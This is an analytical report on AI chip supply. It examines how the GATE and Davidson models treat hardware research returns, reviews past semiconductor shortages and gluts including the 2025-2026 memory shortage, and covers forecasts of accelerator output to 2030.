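In IBS's figures, the capital cost per wafer of yearly capacity rises from $33,000 at 3 nanometers to $47,000 at 2. A 2-nanometer wafer therefore has to yield 40 percent more compute for a dollar spent on fabs to buy as much compute as it did at 3 nanometers. The Taipei Times reports a 10 to 15 percent gain in speed at the same power, so denser chips or better designs have to add another 22 to 27 percent.

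Failure to reach that 40 percent would barely show up in a price-performance trend. The more expensive fab adds only about $100 to the cost of a $30,000 accelerator over five years, and a slightly better design could make up for that. Accelerators can therefore keep getting cheaper per operation even as each addition to the world's compute requires more EUV machines and cleanroom space.

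## What research buys: statistical estimates for chip price-performance

Davidson's model and GATE both use the history of chips to estimate how much a given amount of chip research improves price-performance. This estimate determines the extent to which better chips can make up for a slow supply of new ones.

### The equation and its exponents

In *GATE*, price-performance H grows according to this rule:

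growth rate of H = θ × I^λ / H^φ

The variable I is the year's spending on hardware research. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra spending speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the spending doubles the growth rate. A lower value means some of the extra money is wasted, for example because laboratories duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) sets how much harder progress becomes as chips improve. The constant θ (theta) scales the result so that the simulation starts at the growth rate Epoch AI observed.

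By default, λ is 0.14, φ is 0.0769 and research spending starts at $100 billion a year. H initially grows at a continuous rate of 27.5 percent a year, or 32 percent with compounding. Doubling research spending would raise the continuous rate to 30.3 percent, and doubling H would lower it to 26.1 percent.

If spending keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth of H settles where the two effects cancel:

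λ × growth of spending = φ × growth of H

In the long run, H therefore grows λ/φ times as fast as research spending. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

The best-known evidence on chip research comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They examined Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year.

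The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, using patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned chips. It then divides the total by the average income of American men with a degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, so a general rise in salaries isn't counted as extra research.

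Effort measured this way rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling at about the same pace. Each unit of effort therefore produced an eighteenth as much growth as before, a decline of 6.8 percent a year. Depending on whose research is counted, the decline is 8-fold under the narrowest industry-wide definition, 26-fold under the broadest and about 350-fold for Intel alone. Intel's figure is unrepresentative because the company did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

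Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that constant exponential growth is an odd yardstick. Chips had already become 32 million times as dense, so nobody should be surprised that the next doubling takes many more researchers than the first. This is a fair objection to calling the result a decline in productivity, but it doesn't affect GATE, where φ already makes each doubling harder than the last.

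The same data can be used to estimate the returns to research. Dividing 35 percent growth in transistor counts by 6.8 percent growth in research effort gives 5.1. The narrowest industry-wide definition of effort gives 7.3, and the broadest gives 4.6. These figures are for transistors per chip, but buyers of AI hardware care about operations per dollar.

### Davidson's 5.2

Davidson estimated the returns to research, measured in operations per dollar, in his *Takeoff speeds report*. He took research spending from the Bloom data, adjusted it for inflation and extended it past 2015. For each period he divided the growth in price-performance by the growth in cumulative research spending.

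| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of price-performance | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 to 2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 1970 to 2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008 to 2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 2006 to 2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

He chose the GPU figure, 5.2, as his central estimate. GATE adopts it and quotes a range of 4.3 to 7.1, which is the spread between periods, not a margin of error. The similar figure for transistors, 5.1, supports this estimate less than it appears to, because both calculations use the same research data.

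The table allows a rough test of the method. Someone who had measured returns of 7.1 in 2008, and who knew how fast research spending would grow over the next ten years, would have predicted that price-performance would grow 38 percent a year. It actually grew 23 percent a year. Slower growth in research spending accounts for about 60 percent of the drop in annual price-performance growth from 61 to 23 percent, and the rest shows up as a fall in returns.

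The total also depends on which research counts as chip research. Davidson used about $80 billion a year for semiconductors, but notes that computing and electronics together would come to about $400 billion. He suggests that the narrow total matters more over a few years, and that the broad one matters more when progress requires entirely new kinds of computer.

### How GATE adapts the estimate

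Epoch AI needed two exponents, λ and φ, but had only their ratio. For λ, it started from an estimate for the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. That estimate, 0.4, measures how Stockfish's progress responded to extra programmers. Epoch AI multiplied it by 0.35 to convert from researchers to money, to get 0.14. For φ, it divided 0.4 by Davidson's 5.2 to get 0.0769.

Epoch AI thus scaled down λ but calculated φ from the original 0.4. GATE's returns to research are therefore 0.14/0.0769, or 1.8, instead of the 5.2 it cites. Converting returns to researchers into returns to money would not justify the lower figure, because Davidson already measured research in dollars.

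With returns to research of 1.8, holding growth in chip price-performance at 27.5 percent a year requires research spending to grow about 15 percent a year (27.5/1.8), before allowing for any physical limit. With returns of 5.2, spending would need to grow about 5 percent a year.

GATE could recover the 5.2 by either lowering φ to 0.027 or restoring λ to 0.4, and the choice between these corrections matters more than the original error. The table shows price-performance after ten years as a multiple of its starting value, including GATE's limit on efficiency.

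| Setting | Returns to research | Spending stays at $100 billion a year | Spending jumps to $1 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATE's defaults | 1.8 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| φ lowered to 0.027 | 5.2 | 10.7 | 22.5 |
| λ raised to 0.4 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 90 |

With GATE's defaults, spending an extra $9 trillion on research over a decade only about doubles price-performance compared with flat spending. Lowering φ barely changes that, but lowering λ to 0.4 raises the gain to more than ninefold. In a ten-year AI boom, λ matters far more than the long-run returns, and Epoch AI bases its value for λ on a chess program.

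Evidence about λ for chips is scarce. Bloom and colleagues used a value of 1, partly because their measure already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid researchers. They add that there is no consensus on the right value, and that duplication and a shortage of talent could well reduce the gains from trying to double research in a single year. A sudden AI boom would be such a case, so a low λ seems reasonable for GATE, but the data provide no basis for choosing 0.14 over 0.4.

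### A limit that slows progress from the start

Chips can't improve forever, so GATE caps H at 10²³ operations a year per dollar, 100,000 times its starting value. The growth rate from the research equation is multiplied by this factor:

(log of the cap − log of H) / (log of the cap − log of the starting H)

The cap is five orders of magnitude above the starting level, so each tenfold improvement removes a fifth of the original growth rate. Once price-performance has improved tenfold, growth is 20 percent lower than the research equation alone would give. After a thousandfold improvement, it is 60 percent lower.

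With λ at 0.14, offsetting the cap's effect takes a great deal of money. At the start of the simulation, holding growth at 27.5 percent requires research spending to rise by 32 percent a year, more than twice the rate needed without the cap. At that growth rate, chips become ten times as good in just over eight years, when research would cost $1.7 trillion a year with the cap and about $350 billion without it. By the time chips are a hundred times as good, research with the cap would cost $48 trillion a year, so GATE's planner would let growth slow long before then.

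Epoch AI bases the cap on energy, following a method of Davidson's. It starts from the same best-case efficiency as the heat limit, 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, and assumes that electricity falls to a cent per kilowatt-hour. A dollar then buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules, enough for roughly 10²⁴ operations. Spread over a ten-year life, that is 10²³ operations per dollar each year.

The estimate of 5 × 10¹⁵ is for 4-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up four binary digits. GATE's starting value uses the H100's speed at 16 bits, for which the paper gives an energy limit of about 3 × 10¹⁴. Using 16 bits throughout would lower the cap to about 10,000 times today's efficiency. The ten-year life is also hard to reconcile with GATE's assumption that 30 percent of chips drop out each year, and a shorter life would raise the cap.

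The energy calculation limits how much computing a dollar of electricity can buy, but H measures how much a dollar of hardware can buy. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore, in principle, raise H even after energy efficiency had stopped improving. The cap is best read as a guess that progress will slow within a few orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI allows the cap to be a hundred times higher or lower.

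### How fast price-performance is rising now

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent). The estimate covers 24 chips, weighted by spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives 49 percent. It also gives 2.5-fold annual growth in the total computing power of chips sold each quarter. On a logarithmic scale, better price-performance therefore accounts for somewhat over two fifths of that growth, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

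Most other estimates are lower and cover longer periods. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits trends to Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers whole machines.

| Source | Hardware | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | GPUs, 2006 to 2022 | 32% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007 to 2025, 32-bit | 31% |
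| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, 16-bit | 41% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | AI supercomputers, 2019 to March 2025, 16-bit | 36% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | The same machines, fastest available precision | 51% |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 49% |

*All rates include compounding. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust prices for inflation, which makes their growth look slightly slower.*

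At GATE's starting rate, chip price-performance takes 8.4 years to improve tenfold, compared with 5.8 years at 49 percent a year. Davidson's method instead predicted that price-performance growth would keep slowing in the 2020s until investors took notice of AI, because total semiconductor research was growing more slowly. He allowed that research on AI chips might grow faster, which probably happened.

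Still, the 49 percent estimate is based on twelve quarters of data and essentially one change of chip generation. Performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then about doubled each year once Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for most spending. Fitting the trend to either half alone would give a modeller a very different starting value.

### Other explanations for the trend

Davidson's model assumes that research causes every gain in price-performance, a simplification he acknowledges. Research spending and price-performance both rose for decades, but the ratio of their growth rates doesn't show that research caused the gains. Causation may also run partly in reverse, since better chips bring in sales that pay for more research.

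Besides research, one possible explanation for the improvement in chip price-performance is experience in production. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik, 2013) tested this rule and several others on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a rule that cost falls exponentially with time did almost as well. The two rules are hard to tell apart because output of most of the products grew exponentially. The same problem arises with chips, because research spending, cumulative output and elapsed time all rose together.

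The two explanations imply different effects from a fab shortage. Suppose price-performance and cumulative chip output both rise by 30 percent a year, and a shortage then halves the growth of output. If research causes the gains, chips keep improving at 30 percent a year, and better designs partly make up for the missing fabs. If production experience causes them, improvement slows to about 15 percent a year, so the shortage reduces both the supply of chips and the rate at which they improve. GATE allows only for the research explanation. Both probably contribute, since a firm learns how to raise yields by running wafers but doesn't invent a new transistor that way.

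Some of the measured progress comes from less precise arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, and argue that counting this as progress nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress in some popular comparisons. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the switch to lower precision accounts for about a quarter of the growth in the 51 percent figure. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring only 32-bit performance, but notes that AI training usually runs faster at lower precision. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

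A developer who can train an equally good model with 8-bit arithmetic gets more from her hardware, so these gains are real. But they can't continue for long, because going from 4 bits per number to a single bit takes only two halvings.

Specialised circuits provided another gain that designers can't keep repeating. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and units dedicated to multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI, in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that together these raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Without that gain, their 16-bit trend would fall from 41 percent a year to about 24 percent.

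Memory bandwidth per dollar, where bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch data, rose far more slowly in the same study, by 7.8 percent a year. Over ten years at those rates, a dollar would buy 31 times as many 16-bit operations but about twice the bandwidth. The trend in operations per dollar therefore overstates what buyers gain for work limited by fetching data, which includes much of the running of large models.

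Prices also include the seller's margin. The H100 is the clearest example in Epoch AI's data. Its performance per dollar rose by 25 percent between early 2023 and late 2025 without any research, because Nvidia's price for the same chip fell from about $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose. Epoch AI also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, but Nvidia's at what customers pay. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025. If buyers shift towards such chips, average price-performance will jump even if neither company has improved anything.

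These problems mostly make the trend look faster than research alone would make it. Rising margins would make it look slower, because Nvidia would keep part of the gain its engineers produced.

### From the laboratory to the data centre

GATE applies each year's research to all chips bought from that year on, but chips shipping this year are based on research from several years ago. An idea for a better design has to become a complete layout and go through test production before volume production can begin. A new design can often use an existing manufacturing process, but a new process takes five to seven years to develop and ramp up, according to TSMC's chief executive.

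A new generation of chips spreads quickly once it is on sale. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell chips made up 20 percent of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, 60 percent two quarters later and 79 percent by the end of 2025. These figures cover chips sold, some of which weren't yet in operation.

A delay of this kind does less harm than a delay in building fabs, because earlier research keeps improving chips until the extra spending produces results. If research spending rises tenfold overnight, price-performance growth in GATE immediately rises from 27.5 to 38 percent. With a two-year lag, growth stays at 27.5 percent for two years, after which price-performance is about 19 percent below GATE's figure. If λ were 0.4, growth in GATE would jump to 69 percent and the shortfall would be 56 percent, because more of the progress would depend on new research.

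AI may be able to shorten the design stage. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021) trained a system to arrange the large blocks of a chip. In less than six hours, it produced layouts that they judged at least as good as those of human engineers, and Google used it to help design its own AI chips. Markov (2023) disputed the result in *The False Dawn*, arguing that existing commercial software did the job better and faster. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve computer code, had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip. Placing blocks and trimming circuits are small parts of a chip project, so neither result shows that whole chips reach customers sooner.

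Nvidia's release dates don't show a clear speed-up either. Its main data-centre generations came out in 2020, 2022 and 2024, followed by an upgraded Blackwell in 2025. AI tools may still have made those chips better without bringing them out earlier.

Even much faster design would shorten only part of the wait for a new chip. If a chip took two years to design and one year to test and bring into volume production, halving the design time would cut the total from three years to two. Customers would get each improvement a year earlier, which at GATE's starting rate is a one-time gain of 32 percent in price-performance. Growth would then continue at the old rate unless the tools also made research more productive.

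## Shortages, gluts and investment cycles as evidence of how supply responds

Chip demand has jumped several times since the late 1990s, and each time prices gave chipmakers a strong reason to expand. These episodes are the closest thing to experiments on chip supply. Several ended in heavy losses, which still affect how chipmakers respond to AI.

### Why a construction delay leads to gluts

Suppose an industry can make 100 chips a year and sells them at $10, which just covers its costs. Each year 20 units of capacity wear out and firms order 20 to replace them. New capacity opens two years after firms order it. In year 1 demand rises permanently, to 150 chips a year at $10. The price rises by $1 for every 10 chips of shortfall and falls by $1 for every 10 units of spare capacity. Firms look only at the current price, and order 10 more units for each dollar above $10 and 10 fewer for each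 dollar below it.

| Year | Demand at $10 | Capacity | Price | New capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | $10 | 20 |
| 1 | 150 | 100 | $15 | 70 |
| 2 | 150 | 100 | $15 | 70 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | $10 | 20 |
| 4 | 150 | 200 | $5 | 0 |
| 5 | 150 | 200 | $5 | 0 |
| 6 | 150 | 180 | $7 | 0 |
| 7 | 150 | 160 | $9 | 10 |
| 8 | 150 | 140 | $11 | 30 |
| 9 | 150 | 130 | $12 | 40 |

The orders from year 1 are enough to end the shortage in year 3. But in year 2 none of that capacity has opened and the price is still $15, so firms order the extra 50 units again, which causes the glut. They then stop ordering while old lines keep wearing out, and by year 8 there is another shortage, although demand hasn't changed since year 1.

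If firms in year 2 had subtracted what was already on order, they would have ordered 20 units and capacity would have stayed at 150 from year 3. A single planner would make that subtraction, but competing chipmakers may not, because each knows its own orders much better than its rivals'.

Economists have studied overinvestment during booms in shipping, where new vessels also take years to arrive. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) found that shipowners ordered heavily when earnings were high and then earned poor returns. Its model fit the data only if owners overestimated how long booms would last and partly ignored their competitors' orders. *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (Kalouptsidi, 2014) modelled forward-looking owners, using second-hand ship prices to infer what they expected a ship to earn. Removing the construction delay from that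 model made investment higher and more volatile. So a delay postpones supply and also leads forward-looking investors to order less. The size of this effect may differ for fabs, which are more specialised than ships.

### The crashes of 2001 and 2019

World chip sales reached $204 billion in 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, and fell 32 percent to $139 billion in 2001, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade group. Sales didn't pass the 2000 level until 2004. The price of DRAM, the working memory in computers, fell by about 90 percent between mid-2000 and late 2001. Chipmakers cut their spending on tools from about $48 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2002. A fab typically takes about two years to build, so one begun at the peak would have been ready at the bottom of the slump.

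Makers of network equipment had inflated demand by ordering more parts than they needed, to be sure of getting enough. In 2001, Cisco alone wrote off more than $2 billion of excess stock.

The next large cycle was in memory. Sales of memory chips doubled from $77 billion in 2016 to $158 billion in 2018, according to the industry trade group, then fell by a third in 2019. Most of the swing came from price changes, since DRAM prices more than doubled and then fell by over half. Samsung doubled its capital spending on chips in 2017, to about 27 trillion won. SK hynix, the other big Korean memory maker, announced a new fab in Cheongju in December 2016 and opened it 22 months later, in October 2018, just as prices were starting to fall. Although that is fast for a fab, the plant missed most of the boom.

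### The pandemic shortage

In 2020 and 2021 people bought more electronics while fires, storms and lockdowns interrupted chip production. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) summarises answers from more than 150 companies. Median demand for the chips that buyers struggled to get was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019. The median buyer's stock of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days' supply to less than five. Many of the scarce chips were old designs, such as the microcontrollers in cars and medical devices. The department planned to look into claims of unusually high prices.

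The inventory figures help explain why shortages turn into gluts. Rebuilding a stock from 5 days to 40 takes 35 days' worth of chips, or about 10 percent of a year's purchases. To a chipmaker, those orders look like any other demand, but they stop once the buyer has restocked.

Existing fabs could add little output because they had been running at over 90 percent of capacity since the second quarter of 2020. The trade group expected the industry's capital spending to reach nearly $150 billion in 2021, though it had never exceeded $115 billion before. Some of the new capacity that firms had already announced would start producing in the second half of 2022 at the earliest, about two years after the shortage began.

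By then sales of computers and phones were falling. World chip sales fell 8 percent in 2023, and memory makers did much worse. The American company Micron lost $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023 as its revenue halved. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. Micron cut its capital spending from about $12 billion to $7 billion. Cuts like these probably made the next shortage worse, just as the years without orders in the example lead to the shortage of year 8.

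### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

AI caused that shortage. On its June call with investors, Micron said it expected data centres to take more than twice as many bits of memory in 2026 as in 2024 (*MU Q3 2026 Earnings*, 2026). In one quarter, its DRAM prices rose by a little over 60 percent, while the number of bits it shipped rose by only a few percent. Its gross margin for the quarter to September was 87 percent. SK hynix (2026) reported a quarterly operating margin of 80 percent, up from a record 76 percent the quarter before.

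Capital spending rose more slowly than revenue. In December 2025 Micron planned to spend about $20 billion in fiscal 2026, MarketBeat (2025) reported. It spent $27.4 billion, or 21 percent of its $133 billion revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). TSMC typically spends a larger share, 30 to 50 percent. Micron expects to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 alone, but most of the increase over its earlier plans pays for building cleanrooms that will be available from late 2028. Tools must then be installed, so the extra memory will probably arrive in 2029, more than three years after the shortage began.

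Fabs already under way will open sooner. Micron's first new Idaho fab should produce wafers in mid-2027 and its second in late 2028. Samsung expects mass production at its fourth Pyeongtaek fab in 2027 or later, and its fifth won't operate before 2028, according to *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027* (Chee, 2026). Micron's New York fab won't reach full production until 2030, according to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, as cited in PC Gamer's *Micron's new DRAM factory reportedly doesn't come online until 2030*.

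High prices have sped up construction only slightly so far. SK hynix brought its next fab, in Yongin, forward by three months, to February 2027, according to PC Gamer's *'We have to support memory consumption for AI infrastructure'*. Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan and now expects meaningful shipments from it in mid-2027, about a quarter earlier than planned. Both companies were earning record profits on every chip they could make, so they would surely have paid to finish a year sooner if that had been possible.

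Micron has repeatedly pushed back its forecast of when the memory shortage will ease. In December 2025 it expected shortages through 2026 and beyond. In June it expected them to last beyond 2027, with supply gradually improving in 2028. By the end of September it expected supply to be "much tighter" in both 2027 and 2028 and gave no date for a return to balance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* (2026). Samsung expects 2027 to be worse than 2026 and the shortage to last through 2028, Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung*. In July, SK hynix expected the shortage to peak in 2027 and continue through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026). It repeated the 2030 date in October.

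Memory makers have a motive to forecast long shortages, because customers who expect them sign long contracts more readily. The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expects relief earlier than the memory makers do. It forecasts that the supply gap will narrow significantly in 2027 and sees a possible market pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors had already begun to worry in July about a return to oversupply.

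The widely repeated forecast that memory makers will meet only about 60 percent of demand by the end of 2027 makes more sense for high-bandwidth memory alone, which is how Maruccia reports it in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. Chee, relaying Nikkei Asia, applies it to memory in general and writes that ending the shortage would take production growth of 12 percent a year, compared with 7.5 percent under current plans. Two years of growth at 7.5 percent instead of 12 would leave output only 8 percent short, far less than the 40 percent shortfall in the forecast.

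### How much extra supply a high price buys

The elasticity of supply is roughly the percentage increase in output for each 1 percent increase in price. Micron's figures give a crude estimate of about 0.06 over one quarter, based on a 62 percent rise in price and a 3 percent rise in bits, both measured on a logarithmic scale.

The estimated elasticity for a full year is higher, at 0.16. Micron's DRAM revenue in that quarter was 4.4 times what it had been a year earlier, and the company expected its output of bits to grow by a low to mid 20s percentage in 2026, about the same as the industry's. These figures imply that prices rose to about 3.6 times their earlier level. The estimate overstates the response to the shortage, because memory makers raise their output of bits in most years anyway. On the other hand, high-bandwidth memory takes more wafer capacity per bit, so counting bits understates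 how much factories increased production. Part of the price rise also came from selling more expensive products.

GATE's supply of compute responds much more strongly. With its default settings and a given stock of chips, the elasticity works out as:

elasticity = 1/3 + 1/(6x)

Here x is again the year's new compute as a share of the existing stock, and the price is the cost of the last chip. The elasticity is 0.67 at x = 0.5 and never falls below a third, however large the expansion. A 3.6-fold rise in the cost of the last chip would raise new compute from half the existing stock to slightly more than all of it within a year. Memory makers responded to a similar price rise by producing about a fifth more bits.

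Even an exponent of 5, the steepest in Epoch AI's range, keeps the supply elasticity above 0.25. An exponent above 10 would match the memory data, but supply would then respond just as weakly in 2030, after the new fabs had opened. A construction delay fits both periods better because it allows almost no response at first and a large one later.

The memory shortage also shows that some of the extra money buyers pay goes to shareholders. GATE counts the cost of fast expansion as resources used up, but SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026. Buyers still get less for their money. Memory makes up roughly 35 percent of capital spending on AI infrastructure, according to a Bank of America analyst quoted in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If memory prices rose by another 60 percent, a fixed budget would buy about 17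 percent less equipment, even though the equipment would cost hardly any more to make.

Buyers can adapt to a shortage faster than factories can. Some of SK hynix's customers may use high-bandwidth memory with eight layers instead of 12, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The same number of memory dies then makes 50% more stacks, so customers can build more accelerators, though each has less memory unless the dies hold more. A model that requires a fixed amount of every component would leave out this adjustment and overstate the shortage.

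### Why chipmakers hold back

A fab has few other uses, so its owner can't recover the cost of building it if demand disappears. Delaying construction can therefore make sense even when the investment looks profitable, a standard argument in the economics of investment under uncertainty.

Suppose a fab costs $20 billion. Its future profits are worth $36 billion if the boom lasts and $10 billion if a glut follows, and the two are equally likely. Building now gains $3 billion on average. A firm that waits a year to see whether the boom lasts, and builds only if it does, gains $16 billion half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages $8 billion, or $7.3 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent, so waiting is worth more than twice as much as building now. The calculation assumes that no rival takes the firm's customers in the meantime, and fear of losing them pushes chipmakers to build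 sooner.

Chipmakers talk and act as if waiting had value. According to PC Gamer, a Samsung representative told investors in 2025 that the company would protect long-term profitability "rather than rapidly expanding facilities". 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* that SK hynix is building the frames of its new fabs early but opening the cleanrooms in stages, and will install tools as demand requires. Building the frames early shortens the eventual delay while committing only a small part of the money.

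Chipmakers also have to guess how much of the demand is real. A buyer who needs 100 chips and expects to receive 60 percent of any order has a reason to order 167. SK hynix says that customers are asking for more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as it can supply, and that the volumes under negotiation reflect actual purchasing plans, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Even sincere plans can add up to more chips than are needed. If three AI companies each buy enough chips to serve half the market, a third of the chips will be unnecessary.

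### What customers can guarantee

Customers can take over some of the risk. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 agreements in which buyers must pay for agreed volumes whether or not they take them. Most of the large ones run for five years, to the end of 2030. The agreements cover about a fifth of Micron's DRAM volume over that period and a third of its flash memory, which computers use for storage. Customers committed $22 billion in deposits and similar guarantees, about 80 percent of Micron's capital spending in 2026. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, Chen reports, and SK hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

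In the fab example, suppose a contract raised the fab's value in a glut from $10 billion to $20 billion. The average gain from building now would then be $8 billion, compared with $7.3 billion from waiting, so the firm would build. Consistent with this, Micron cited the agreements when it raised its spending plans for fiscal 2027.

The agreements offer less protection than they seem to. At minimum prices and volumes, 14 of Micron's 16 agreements guarantee about $100 billion through 2030, less than two quarters of its revenue at the September rate. A fab that opens in late 2028 would have about two years of guaranteed sales, and its owner would bear the risk for the rest of the fab's life. Some Chinese technology companies have reportedly asked for contracts through 2035, which would cover a new fab for much longer.

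Many of the agreements also cap the price at about its spring 2026 level. That helps buyers plan, but it limits what Micron would earn from expanding if the shortage got worse. Contracts mostly increase how much capacity chipmakers order. They don't speed up cleanroom construction, so they shorten the delay only by removing the time firms would have spent waiting for proof of demand.

### What a planner who never fears a glut leaves out

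AI demand should make chipmakers more willing to expand than they were in earlier booms, because it is larger and may keep growing for years instead of fading once buyers have refilled their stocks. SK hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by around 25 percent in 2027. In the numerical example, capacity exceeds demand by a third at the peak of the glut. Demand growing at 25 percent a year would absorb that excess in about 16 months, whereas with flat demand the glut lasts four years. Overbuilding is therefore less harmful to chipmakers if demand keeps growing this fast.

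A pause in AI spending would leave a bigger surplus than in the example. Chipmakers that had ordered for 25 percent growth a year and got none for two years would have about 56 percent more capacity than they needed. Neither chipmakers nor their customers can tell in advance which future they face.

GATE's baseline planner foresees demand perfectly, so it never suffers losses that would make it cut investment. The optional version in which automation may stall comes closest to modeling a fear of gluts, but its planner buys chips that soon wear out and has no fabs that could stand idle, so a wrong guess costs it less than it would cost a chipmaker. Davidson's investors don't hesitate either once they have woken up to AI.

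Both models leave out chipmakers' caution, so their chip supply responds too early. If chipmakers wait a year for proof that demand will last, and construction and half the production ramp then take three years, the extra capacity arrives four years after demand rises. A modeller should therefore add the year of waiting to the delay.

Leaving out mistakes can have the opposite effect. In the numerical example, the firms that ordered twice had an average capacity of 151 a year over the first nine years, compared with 139 under perfect coordination. The firms would lose money, but chip buyers, including AI developers, would benefit from lower prices. The effect on the date of full automation therefore depends on when the glut comes. Extra capacity in 2029 could bring the date forward, but if it led chipmakers to stop ordering for three years, the resulting shortage could push the date back.

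## Bottom-up forecasts of AI chip output to 2030

GATE and Davidson's model calculate chip supply from spending. Industry analysts instead count the machines and factories that will exist and work out how many accelerators these could make. These counts are most reliable a few years ahead. For 2029 and 2030, analysts have to guess how many more machines and factories chipmakers will order.

### From machines to accelerators

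The analyst divides the world's yearly supply of leading-edge wafers, advanced packaging and HBM by the amount of each that one accelerator uses. The smallest of the three results is the most accelerators the industry can make in a year. EUV tools affect this number indirectly by limiting how many leading-edge wafers chipmakers can process. Memory makers also use EUV tools.

Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data on chip components, gives the supply figures for a worked example. Suppose every accelerator made in 2025 had been like Nvidia's B300, an upgraded Blackwell with two large dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM.

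| Input | World supply in 2025 | Use per accelerator | Accelerators if AI got all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 3 to 5 nanometers | 3.8 million | 1/25 of a wafer | 96 million |
| Packaging wafers (CoWoS) | 640,000 | 1/16 of a wafer | 10 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | $4,300 | 8 million |

The figure of 25 accelerators per processor wafer comes from the earlier cost example. The figure of 16 per packaging wafer is a guess based on the size of the package, which is so large that much of the round wafer is wasted. The memory cost is based on an assumed price of $15 a gigabyte, the top of the range Epoch AI gives for an older type of HBM.

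Memory is the scarcest input in this example. Doubling its supply would have raised output only from 8 million to 10 million, because packaging would then have run out. Real production included many smaller chips, but Epoch AI also concludes that packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025.

### Two forecasts and how they have fared

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, examined whether developers could keep quadrupling the size of their training runs every year. It projected that production of data-centre GPUs would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year, in line with growth in packaging and HBM. Leading-edge wafer production was projected to grow by only 5 to 20 percent a year, with about a fifth of the wafers going to these GPUs.

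The study measured chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing power of an H100 counts as two. Its median estimate was that a single developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. If that developer owned a fifth of the world's AI chips and used 80 percent of its share for training, the median would imply a world total of about 625 million H100-equivalents.

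Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a similar count for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, with a factor of 1.35 from better chips and 1.65 from a larger volume of chips. He thought packaging and memory capacity would double every year, but that more complicated products would use up some of the gain. He expected a shortage of wafers to cut growth in chip volume after 2027 from 65 to about 25 percent a year.

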